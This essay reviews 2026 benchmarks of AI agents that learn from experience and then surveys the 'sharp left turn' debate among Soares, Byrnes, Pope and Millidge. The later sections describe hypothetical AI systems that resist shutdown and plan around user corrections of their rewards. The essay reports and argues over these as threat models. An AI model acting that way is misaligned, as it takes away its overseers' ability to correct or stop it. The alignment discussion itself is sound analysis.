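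### Separating learning from ability

An agent may do better late in a series of tasks only because the later tasks are easier. Suppose the sales assistant works through a month of requests, and its success rate rises from 40% in the first week to 55% in the last. A copy handles the same requests, but the developer wipes its memory before each one. The copy's success rate rises from 40% to 50%. It cannot have learned from earlier requests, so easier work accounts for ten of the assistant's fifteen points and learning for the other five.

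The developer then gives the assistant the first week's requests again, and it succeeds on 35% of them, five percentage points lower than before. This drop is forgetting, and a test that only compared the assistant with its copy over the month would miss it.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, based their main measure on a memoryless copy of this kind. They call the difference in score the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide it by the copy's room for improvement:

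normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

In the made-up case, the copy is 50 points short of a 100% success rate in the last week and the assistant is five points ahead of it, so the normalised gain for that week is 10%. But the benchmark averages over the whole series. If both success rates rise steadily, the assistant averages 47.5% and the copy 45%, so the gain is 2.5 points out of a possible 55, or about 4.5%. An agent therefore scores higher if it learns early.

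### Modest gains, mostly from keeping the whole history

The benchmark covers software engineering, database queries, disease outbreaks, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker. Each task contains facts that an agent can discover as it works but could not have learned in training. In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent has to notice that part of what it knows is out of date.

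In the radio task, the agent reads 90 scans one after another and reports which channels are occupied. Transmitters go silent for long periods, so an agent that sees only the current scan will miss some of them.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system, eight of which are in the table. The second column compares each system with the same model without memory, and the third compares every system with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without memory.

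| System and model | Normalised gain | Score relative to GPT-5.4 without memory | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Whole history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.60 |
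| Notepad the model edits itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of advice, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Whole history in context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.20 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of its possible improvement, so these agents learn, but not much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, which did worse than the plain history and cost more than three times as much, but not for Mem0, which had the same gain as the plain history with the same model. Mem0's overall score was lower, but the difference was well within the margins of error.

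Gain alone can make a system look better than it is. With the notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% over its own copy but finished only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 without any memory, because the copy was so far behind GPT-5.4.

The gains were also uneven. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, whereas even the best system overall learned almost nothing about poker or the software project. Experts had confirmed that the disease task contained a pattern to learn, but no system found it. The agents seem to have followed misleading correlations instead. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it after feedback contradicted it. The sales assistant would have this problem if it decided on Monday that the export button was fine and still believed so after feedback to the contrary.

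Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, found gains across a broader range of work. They set 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics), ordered roughly from easy to hard, and gave the agent feedback after each task. Three models worked through every field both with and without a memory. Memory helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field.

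The gains ranged from negligible to large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.718 to 0.723 on office work, but from 0.379 to 0.614 on healthcare. On the healthcare questions with one short correct answer, it rose from 0.321 to 0.857. Some of a gain that large may come from learning what form of answer the grader expects, which is useful but isn't medical knowledge.

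Guan and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from writing their lessons up as a library of reusable skills. On average, two models did nearly as well when they only kept the earlier tasks and feedback in their context. The library helped when a task called for a fixed procedure or a strict output format, but the plain context was often better on open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, wrote more skills than the stronger models and reused them less.

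These results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared series of tasks designed so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later with series that left this to chance, in programming, online research and language reasoning. The designed series showed the difference between good and bad memory designs much more clearly. When reuse was left to chance, and on held-out tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse.

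*Continual Learning Bench* and *ContinualSkillBench* also arranged their tasks so that earlier work would help with later tasks. Gains on these benchmarks probably overstate what an agent would learn from a random mixture of requests. They might understate what it would learn in a job like the sales assistant's, where the same report is due every month.

### A head start that mostly disappears

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on machine-learning research, a job that matters a lot for forecasts of AI progress. In each task, an agent had 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and submit the best predictive model it could find. Related tasks came in series of three to five. One version of each agent kept its session and files from task to task, and the other started every task afresh.

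The table gives final scores out of 100. The last column averages the score of the best solution found so far over the whole 30 minutes, so finding a good solution early raises it.

| Agent | Final score, starting afresh | Change in final score with memory | Change in score averaged over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
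| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they had a memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. On average, the agents with a memory were 24 points ahead a quarter of the way through the time and 1.2 points ahead at the end. When Qin and colleagues measured only how much each run improved on its first working solution, the advantage vanished for every agent. Memory gave the agents a quicker or better start, but there is no sign that it made them better at the research that followed.

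Only two agents had lower final scores with memory, and they were the two strongest without it. The drops are tiny and could easily be noise, since Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons once, and when they repeated GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, its gain in final score varied by up to 0.75 points. But the pattern makes sense, because a strong model can work out within half an hour most of what its notes would contain, so it has less to gain from them.

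They also gave agents written summaries of earlier experiments, some from the same series and some from an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the relevant and irrelevant summaries improved the final result by about the same amount, which makes it hard to credit the lessons themselves for the gain. In some runs the summaries did harm. One very specific set kept Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of forecasting model than it might otherwise have chosen.

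Patel could fairly object that five 30-minute tasks give an agent very little experience. In the synthetic tasks, where Qin and colleagues knew exactly what carried over, four of the five agents had a larger speed advantage on the later tasks than on the first. Qin and colleagues suggest trying a series of several hundred tasks, which might show a lasting improvement.

### Five assignments in one job

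The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, are closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments. Each series is set in one role, and the agent has to pass an assignment to see the next. In one series, the agent works for a company whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor core. It lists what has changed in the newer version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, gets the result through a security review, and writes a notice for customers about chips already on sale.

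The designers tested 17 combinations of model and surrounding software. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback after a failure and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 series. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% under the same conditions. The median combination passed the first assignment 62.5% of the time and reached the end of a series 8.3% of the time.

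These figures understate performance on individual assignments, because one failure also counts as a failure on every later assignment in the series. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 103 series, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. After passing one assignment, it passed the next 66% to 85% of the time. That is respectable for work this difficult, and the rate doesn't fall steadily as the series goes on.

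The completion rates could be off by a fair amount because of grading errors. An assignment passes only if the grader, another language model, accepts every item on a checklist averaging 27 items. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items. If its mistakes were independent and always too strict, it would reject more than half of perfect submissions. It can't be that strict, since Opus 5 passed 79% of first assignments at the first attempt.

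The larger problem is that agents kept their notes throughout the exam, so an agent could do well because it had learned from earlier assignments or because it was already good at the work. The designers acknowledge that they would need a run that resets the agent's memory to tell these apart. Comparing one attempt with two measures the value of feedback and a second chance, not the value of memory from earlier assignments. The exam does show how much the surrounding software matters. With a second attempt allowed, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a program called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in one called OpenClaw.

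### What the labs had shipped by December 2026

The large labs have mostly shipped text memory. Lampinen notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that most chat products now keep some written memory of their users. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, writes its own memories and keeps them for 90 days, according to the blog post *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026). *Continual Learning Exam* ranks continual learners in five tiers, from an agent that follows fixed rules about what to remember up to one that chooses its own research problems. It puts Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork on the lowest tier, with signs of the second, because their developers fixed the procedure for saving memories but the agents have some choice about what to save.

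By November, several companies also sold assistants that run all the time. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", which can work on several of a user's computers, and Meta's Muse, which runs on a watch, and likens both to Grok Bot. Running continuously makes these assistants resemble the agent Silver and Sutton described, which lives in one long stream of experience, but it doesn't make them learn.

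No large lab appears to have released a general model whose weights change as a customer uses it. Labs seem to sell fixed models instead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with knowledge up to June, and promised not to retire it before 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A company that built its software on Fable 5.2 could still be using it a year after its release, when the model's built-in knowledge would be 17 months old. Businesses often want a fixed model, since one that changed every night might break a program that worked the day before.

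Lampinen thinks the obstacles to updating weights more often are largely practical. Changing a large model frequently is expensive and technically awkward, and keeping a different version for each user is even more so. The closest thing to learning during use is still Cursor's frequent retraining of its programming model, but each customer's corrections go into a model that all customers share.

Smaller companies are trying to avoid the cost. Tech.eu reported that Devotion AI Labs, a start-up, leaves the large model unchanged and continuously trains small models on one organisation's workflows and corrections. The small models then rewrite each request before it reaches the large one. If this works, at least some of the learning would be stored in the small models' weights. The company was still in commercial discussions with large customers.

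Patel forecast a first version of continual learning for 2026, but the labs shipped very little under that name. Microsoft came close in November, when it released what Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, called updates to the "continuous improvement" of agents. That phrase could mean anything from better instructions to retraining. If memory features count, the forecast came true, but some labs were already selling them when he made it. He was right that agents would not learn on the job as well as people do within the year.

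### What frozen models achieved anyway

AI progress did not slow while continual learning remained unsolved, though it should have if the lack of continual learning had been holding back AI in general.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks could no longer measure such models reliably. However, each task starts from scratch, so the model never needs what it learned on the last one. The large gains METR measured are therefore on the kind of work that least requires continual learning.

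ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer test because a model can't prepare for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, puts the model in small interactive environments it has never seen, without explaining the rules. The model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, as people do in every environment. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own context-management tools, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

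The weights were the same in both of Astra's runs, so the gain of nearly 40 points came from better handling of what the model had already seen, which is a change to s in the update rule and not to θ. Byrnes, who doubts that a model can learn much from its context, could reply that the rules of a small game are nothing like linear algebra, and that the learning ends with the game. Still, anyone who thought in 2025 that models could not learn something new without a change of weights has good reason to give up much of that view.

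Progress in mathematics was about as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected and shortened the set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible correction explains a 90-point difference. On 21 November, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Two days later, *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still checking the proof, so the claim shouldn't carry much weight yet.

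The figure closest to a real job comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it has an interest in impressive numbers. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), a November newsletter, may offer a more recent sign of acceleration. It says evaluators found that the company's pace had doubled, but this is a second-hand account, and "pace" could mean several things.

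AI did still learn, because the labs kept training new models, partly on records of how people had used the old ones. TecAdmin lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. Each was probably frozen on release, but a customer who switched to every new one had, in effect, an assistant that got much better every few months. *Prosaic Continual Learning* had argued that this combination of notes and regular releases would be enough. The record of 2025 and 2026 supports that for the skills that all customers share.

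### Where people still have to help

Patel's complaint was mainly about ordinary work, where the evidence supports him more. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

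A research lab is a good place to look for this problem, since its staff know how to use the models and have strong reasons to make them work. But we can't tell from the figure why people stepped in. They may have been explaining something a colleague would have known after six months, which would support Patel. Or they may just as well have been correcting a mistake or changing their minds about what they wanted. Only the first kind of help would become unnecessary if the agent learned on the job.

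The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 executives for its 2026 report on AI. Tech.eu reports that 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings, almost the same share as the year before. Models improved a great deal between the two surveys, so the share should have risen if firms had mostly been waiting for more intelligent models.

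Devotion's founders think that what models lack is knowledge nobody has written down. One founder, Kevin Li, gives the example of a company with five conflicting sources of data, where a model can only guess which one the finance team trusts. Another, Ian Murrin, argues that many existing products store an expert's correction as one more database entry, which leaves the model no better at the firm's work. The founders have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell a solution to the problem. Li's example is still a good one, but it also shows the argument's limits, because a one-line note solves the problem for good once somebody in finance has said which source to trust.

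The flat earnings figure also has simpler explanations. Firms take time to reorganise, new software costs money before it saves any, competition can force firms to pass the benefit on to customers, and workers may use the time they save to finish earlier. Patel's comparison of AI with skilled immigrants does not rule out these explanations.

A proper test of Patel's claim would compare jobs that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge with jobs that do not, to see whether AI has brought smaller gains in the first group. McKinsey's overall figure can't show this.

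### Know-how, plumbing and experimentation

In a November 2026 post on X, which Raj quotes at length, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang wrote that the gaps keeping models from greatly surpassing people in every field "are no longer intelligence" and that what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He traced this back to December 2024, when models began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American school mathematics competition. In his account, those problems already demanded more raw intelligence than most office jobs do, but models still lacked context, knowledge of particular fields and practical skill. He credited two years of work on these with making models good at programming and cybersecurity.

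He relied on the Riemann claim, which may turn out to be wrong, and he runs AI at a company that sells assistants. But the post was not much of an advertisement, because he also questioned whether people could keep control of systems that improve themselves without limit.

Like Patel, who had been making the point since June 2025, Wang thinks that models are clever enough for most work and that something else is in the way. Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job, whereas Wang lists three gaps that people can mostly fill.

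The two views overlap most on know-how. An AI lab can train the next model on what every accountant knows, so no customer's assistant has to learn it. But no AI lab will ever train a model on how one biology laboratory prepares its slides, which was Patel's example, so a person or an AI has to learn that on the job. Wang wrote "domain-specific", which suggests the first kind of know-how.

Plumbing is the work of connecting a model to the right files, programs and permissions. The sales assistant's trouble with the export button is a plumbing problem. Once an engineer repairs the button, the assistant no longer needs the lesson, so this gap has little to do with learning. Patel would object that similar problems come up in an office every week, and that a good employee works around them without calling an engineer.

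Experimentation, Wang's third gap, is closer to Silver and Sutton's argument than to Patel's. A model can't discover a new drug by thinking alone, because someone has to run the trials. An agent with frozen weights can still run many trials and record the results, so closing this gap requires experience but not continual learning in the weights.

Suppose a company does everything Wang asks by connecting all its systems, writing down its house rules and buying the best model available. If Wang is right, the assistant should be very good within a few weeks. If Patel is right, it will be good in the first month and about as good in the sixth, by which time a person hired at the same time will have overtaken it. Nobody seems to have run that comparison. The longest series that Asawa, Guan, Qin and their colleagues used were 90 scans of a radio band and 100 tasks in one field, both far short of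 six months in a job.

The claim that continual learning was the bottleneck therefore holds up badly for AI in general. Without it, models went from an hour's work to at least two working days' worth on METR's tasks, and learned to master unfamiliar environments within a session. Lampinen had cautioned that continual learning is not obviously necessary for reaching any particular goal, and the mathematics results strongly support him. The narrower claim, that a lack of continual learning is why an assistant with superb exam results still needs supervision in an ordinary office, remains plausible and largely untested.

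## Which dangerous transition would this kind of learning bring about?

An office assistant that remembered every correction would be more useful but not much more dangerous. The alignment researchers who worry about learning from experience are thinking of a far greater ability, one that Silver and Sutton's agents might have but that Patel's ideal video editor would not need.

### The sharp left turn in 2022

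In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares warned of a "sharp left turn" in AI development. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He expected some team eventually to build an AI whose abilities generalise well enough for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. Abilities generalise when they keep working in situations unlike those in training. He thought a single such system could threaten the whole world. It would probably need no training in its most skilled feats, just as people reached the Moon without evolution ever having selected for rocket engineers. At the same moment, he expected, its alignment (the match between its goals and its developers' intentions) would prove shallow and fail to generalise.

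His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. They could not have understood fitness, so selection gave them hunger and sexual desire instead. People later came to understand fitness but did not start pursuing it. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

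Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, whose tests all go well. Its AIs pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from video games, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems takes the turn, and in new domains it still reasons accurately but is no longer willing to let the operators shut it down.

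He compares good reasoning to a well that training keeps pulling systems into, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, much as adding up apples and adding up coins teach the same arithmetic. But good reasoning works for any goal, and he sees nothing that pulls systems as strongly towards the goals their developers intended. Better reasoning may even undo some of the developers' work, because a system that reasons well can see that it will achieve very little if somebody switches it off.

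Soares said that he was summarising his position more than arguing for it. He also admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already in. He was vague about what triggers the turn. He meant intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. An AI that improves its own design was only one way the turn could happen.

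### Open-ended autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's reward proposal, gave a more definite answer in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025). He describes the turn as the transition from AI without open-ended autonomous learning to AI that has it. Such an AI can keep building new knowledge on its own earlier results, in any domain, without people supplying data or corrections.

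His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out with more and better mathematics, although nobody gave them any new material. Similarly, AlphaZero kept getting better at chess for as long as it played itself.

In the comments on his post, Byrnes distinguished this from scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power. He wrote that language models had improved over the previous six months because people had given them more layers, new data and new training methods. Human brains, by contrast, are basically the same as they were 100,000 years ago, and no outside intelligence has enlarged them, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

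Byrnes also distinguished this kind of learning from automated AI research. An AI that builds a better AI by doing what human researchers do would be like early humans breeding or engineering cleverer descendants, which is not how humans made their progress. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads therefore doesn't show whether Claude learns in the way Byrnes means, because a system could do that work without such learning. Automated researchers might still find the missing learning algorithm, which is roughly what Kokotajlo expected and Patel doubted.

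In the post, Byrnes takes no position on whether the change will come from a major new algorithm or a small adjustment to training, but he doesn't see how scaling up the popular methods of the time would produce it alone.

His version has an important advantage over Soares's because people could test for it. They could leave a system alone for a month with no new material, then check whether it had gained knowledge.

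### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes breaks autonomous learning down into three ingredients:

1. Generation, which produces new ideas or variations.
2. Selection, which keeps the ones that work.
3. Open-ended accumulation, which builds new ideas on the successful old ones.

Evolution and science both have all three. A small version would be possible in an office. Suppose the sales assistant finds a wrong total and nobody tells it why. It thinks the cause could be a refund, a currency conversion or a faulty export. It exports a test sheet whose contents it knows, sees that the last column is missing, and rejects the other two explanations. The next week it uses this finding to work out that last year's commission statements must also be wrong. From the corrected statements, it discovers that the company has been rewarding the wrong products. Each step depends on the one before,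 and the manager has not corrected anything.

Language models were already good at generation when Byrnes wrote. They also did some selection, such as noticing while working through a problem that an explanation didn't fit an error message. Byrnes complained that the selection did not accumulate. Someone who realises that a belief is false drops it, and a healthy science leaves the error out of its next textbooks. A released model could keep such a correction only until its context ended, unless its developers trained it again.

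Agents in 2026 can rewrite their own notes in memory files, which supplies part of what was missing. But the agents that Asawa and colleagues tested often held on to wrong beliefs, and such an agent would accumulate its mistakes too. Byrnes's example of generation without enough selection is the misleading AI images that fill some search results.

### Selection by evidence and selection by judgement

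Ideas can fail because the world contradicts them or because somebody sees that they don't make sense. Byrnes treats these as two kinds of selection.

Chess and formal proof are the purest cases of selection by outside evidence. AlphaZero had a built-in simulator that recognised checkmate, so it could always find out who had won. Similarly, the program Lean can check whether a formal mathematical proof is valid. When Byrnes wrote, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, though he warned that this might already be out of date.

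Mathematicians created modern mathematics without proof checkers. They relied on their own sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know, which Byrnes calls discernment. Discernment can improve with practice even though nobody marks the answers. One of his examples is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily, yet rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics. On the account Byrnes follows, Grothendieck could do so because his discernment was exceptional.

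This matters because no program can check an idea in law, military strategy or economics, or tell a company how to align its AI. Quintin Pope, a critic of the sharp left turn hypothesis, argued that a system that can tell its good work from its bad can teach itself a subject by producing many attempts and training on the best. Byrnes thinks this is true but incomplete, because people also get better at telling good work from bad.

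Byrnes anticipates the cynical reply that the fields without outside checks are exactly the ones that have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. A commenter added religion, where people's judgement seems to matter little, because the best predictor of a person's religion is the one they were born into. Byrnes thinks the cynical reply has some truth but is much too strong. If it were also right about AI, that would be fairly reassuring, because autonomous learning would then stay within fields that have good checks.

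Byrnes's main argument for the importance of judgement comes from the sciences, which do have outside evidence. In every field, some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and they often find what they need in published papers that others have analysed badly. He concludes that counting an AI's experiments would not show how far it had gone beyond human knowledge, though he takes Pope to suggest that it would. If he is right, slow physical trials would hold back AI self-improvement less than Silver and Sutton hope, because an agent with excellent judgement would need fewer of them.

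### Why abilities might survive the change when alignment does not

An AI that keeps discovering things also keeps changing its own situation, because each new technology or idea gives it options that nobody considered when training it. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use that the AI itself creates.

Abilities should survive the transition. Proposing ideas and discarding the failures works as well in modern biotechnology as it did in the physics of the 1600s. When a belief is false, some prediction eventually fails, and the learner can correct the belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, described this as "reality hits back". A bad goal isn't corrected this way, because a system that wanted the wrong thing could still be right about every fact and succeed at every plan.

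Byrnes illustrates the danger with a story that he prefers to the usual comparison with evolution. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests groups in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves. Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, the drives for its reward function, and a lifetime of human learning for its training.

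When she comes back in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Some people take drugs to suppress the hunger that she gave them on purpose. She still recognises the drives, but she could hardly have predicted what people would do with them. She could not have found most of this in her tests, because the things that now satisfy the drives did not exist then.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think the outcome is not so bad from Ev's point of view, because humanity has not died out, most people still want children, and their descendants may settle other planets. Byrnes replies that there is no fact about whether Ev would be pleased, since she is fictional and many different intentions would have led her to the same design. He concludes from the story that she would be surprised.

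The story shows that the behaviour of such an AI would be hard to predict, but not that it would be hostile. A commenter made the good objection that people still avoid pain and injury after all these changes, and that AI training would reinforce "don't kill humans" very heavily. Byrnes's reasons for expecting hostility, or at least indifference, come from his separate argument about rewards. *Foom & Doom 2* lists open-ended learning as an additional problem, so a developer who found a good reward function would still have to worry about what that function led to after years of discoveries.

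He thinks careful testing before release would not be enough. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine at least his own mind, but he is still radically uncertain about what people will be like in the distant future.

### Pope's case against the evolutionary comparison

Pope thinks that evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI. Animals learn quickly, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. He roughly estimates that a human brain makes 1.2 billion learning updates in twenty years, so even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes do. In his view, human abilities grew rapidly once people could pass on more of what they learned.

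Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, leaving no vast unused reserve for a new method to draw on. He also expects most alignment techniques to keep working as models improve, because he sees little conflict between them and recent advances in capability.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, and said so in 2021. But he thinks Pope explains only how people pass ideas to each other. Language models already take in huge quantities of human ideas, and they still need to select among their own ideas and build on the results. The human change was also not a single event. Byrnes is confident that if Ev left again and came back after another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked.

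Pope's explanation also fits today's assistants, perhaps better than he intended, because a model with frozen weights loses nearly everything it learns when a session ends. If that loss were keeping models from using much of their ability, agents that keep notes should have improved dramatically in the 2026 tests. They improved only modestly, which is some evidence for Pope's view, but notes probably preserve too little to settle the question.

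Pope makes an exception for AIs that keep refining their own training data. He considers this riskier than AI-assisted research because the feedback could take a system away from human values, though he thinks the risk is manageable. A continual learner that trains on its own work would fall under this exception, so Pope and Byrnes disagree less about this kind of learning than about evolution.

### Whether alignment generalises further than abilities

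In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the opposite of Soares's claim. He reasons that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's grasp of what people want should extend further than its skills. Checking a proof, for example, is usually much easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and people are much better at criticising results than at achieving them.

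He also notes that developers of language models often build the reward model, which scores the main model's answers, by adding a small component to a large existing network. This works well, which suggests that the large network has already learned most of what it needs to know about human values from text. And a system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but that kind of caution doesn't help it build a rocket.

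Byrnes fairly presents the argument that people can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. He has an opinion about making a super-plague, for example, though he doesn't know how to make one. On this argument, if developers can give an AI preferences like that, they can guide it in matters that nobody has mastered yet, and it can ask when it is unsure.

He answers that this assumes the AI's motivation is sturdy. An AI's desire to be obedient may last through ordinary work but not through repeated changes in its concepts and options. In *Foom & Doom 2* he also distinguishes understanding people from caring about them. Hunters and soldiers think carefully about the minds of those they are about to kill, and somebody who sees a man queue for ice cream can learn how to get ice cream, and something about the man, without coming to wish him well.

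*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a similar point about training. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps "acting aligned with human values". The main difficulty is not that the AI misunderstands what its supervisors want.

Millidge argues convincingly that future systems will know what people want, but less convincingly that they will act on it, and he doesn't claim to have settled that question. He says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error. He also warns that a powerful system optimising directly against a weaker reward model may find the model's flaws. Soares had already said that he wouldn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, because they show what a system knows, and he is worried about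 its goals.

### Detailed instructions and steady scaling

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that developers give models a far better specification than Ev gave people. Language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and books of philosophy, and some companies also write detailed rules of conduct for them, whereas Ev had only crude drives. Another commenter thought that goals expressed in concepts should generalise better than goals tied to the senses, such as a taste for sugar, and that an AI could get its goals from language.

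Byrnes had considered a similar plan, in which a developer would try to locate a concept such as human flourishing in a trained AI and make it the AI's goal. He says only that such plans are not completely certain to end in extinction. The goal would have to survive unlimited learning with nobody correcting it, which has no precedent. He also expects developers to have changed their training methods by the time an AI can learn in this way, so the good qualities of current models may not carry over.

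The first commenter also argued that progress would be smooth. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much. He reasoned that if each new model is only about 10% more capable than the last, the methods that aligned the last one will probably work on it, and developers can fix small problems as they appear. He made an exception for AIs that improve themselves, which he wanted banned.

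Byrnes answered that ability rose enormously between stone tools and nuclear weapons with no increase in computing power. The commenter eventually said he understood this kind of learning, found it frightening, and had been responding to arguments about scaling that he had seen elsewhere. The cost of computing is a good reason to expect slow gains from larger models, but little reason to expect them from a model that learns by itself at a fixed size. Byrnes stressed that nobody can settle the matter by observing current systems, because on his account the transition has not begun. That is a fair point about timing, but it also means that good behaviour today can never be strong evidence against his view.

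### Keeping people in the loop

Byrnes accepts that no sharp left turn, as he defines it, would occur if people understood everything the AI understood at every step and corrected it continually. Some commenters thought frequent correction could achieve this. People use language models roughly this way, supplying most of the selection and accumulation themselves.

He expects this to end because an AI that doesn't have to wait for people will do more. He therefore thinks plans to have AI solve alignment are mistaken. Today's kind of AI might make alignment researchers 50% more productive, but he believes a tenfold gain or full replacement would need systems that have already passed the transition. The researchers would then be relying on the systems they hoped to make safe. This argument depends heavily on his doubts about language models, and someone who thinks these models can do research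 without this kind of learning has no reason to accept it.

Silver and Sutton try to keep bad goals in check by letting users correct the agent's rewards. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that a capable agent would plan around the correction.

### What the expectations of 2025 would supply

Several abilities that people expected in 2025 correspond to one of Byrnes's ingredients. None of those people was describing his theory, so the match is only approximate.

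| Ingredient | Expectation of 2025 that would supply it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Silver and Sutton's agents, which try things out for themselves; language models already propose ideas | New concepts that build on one another, if Byrnes is right about the limits of language models |
| Selection by outside evidence | Grounded rewards | Trustworthy measurements in most fields, and enough attempts to learn from them |
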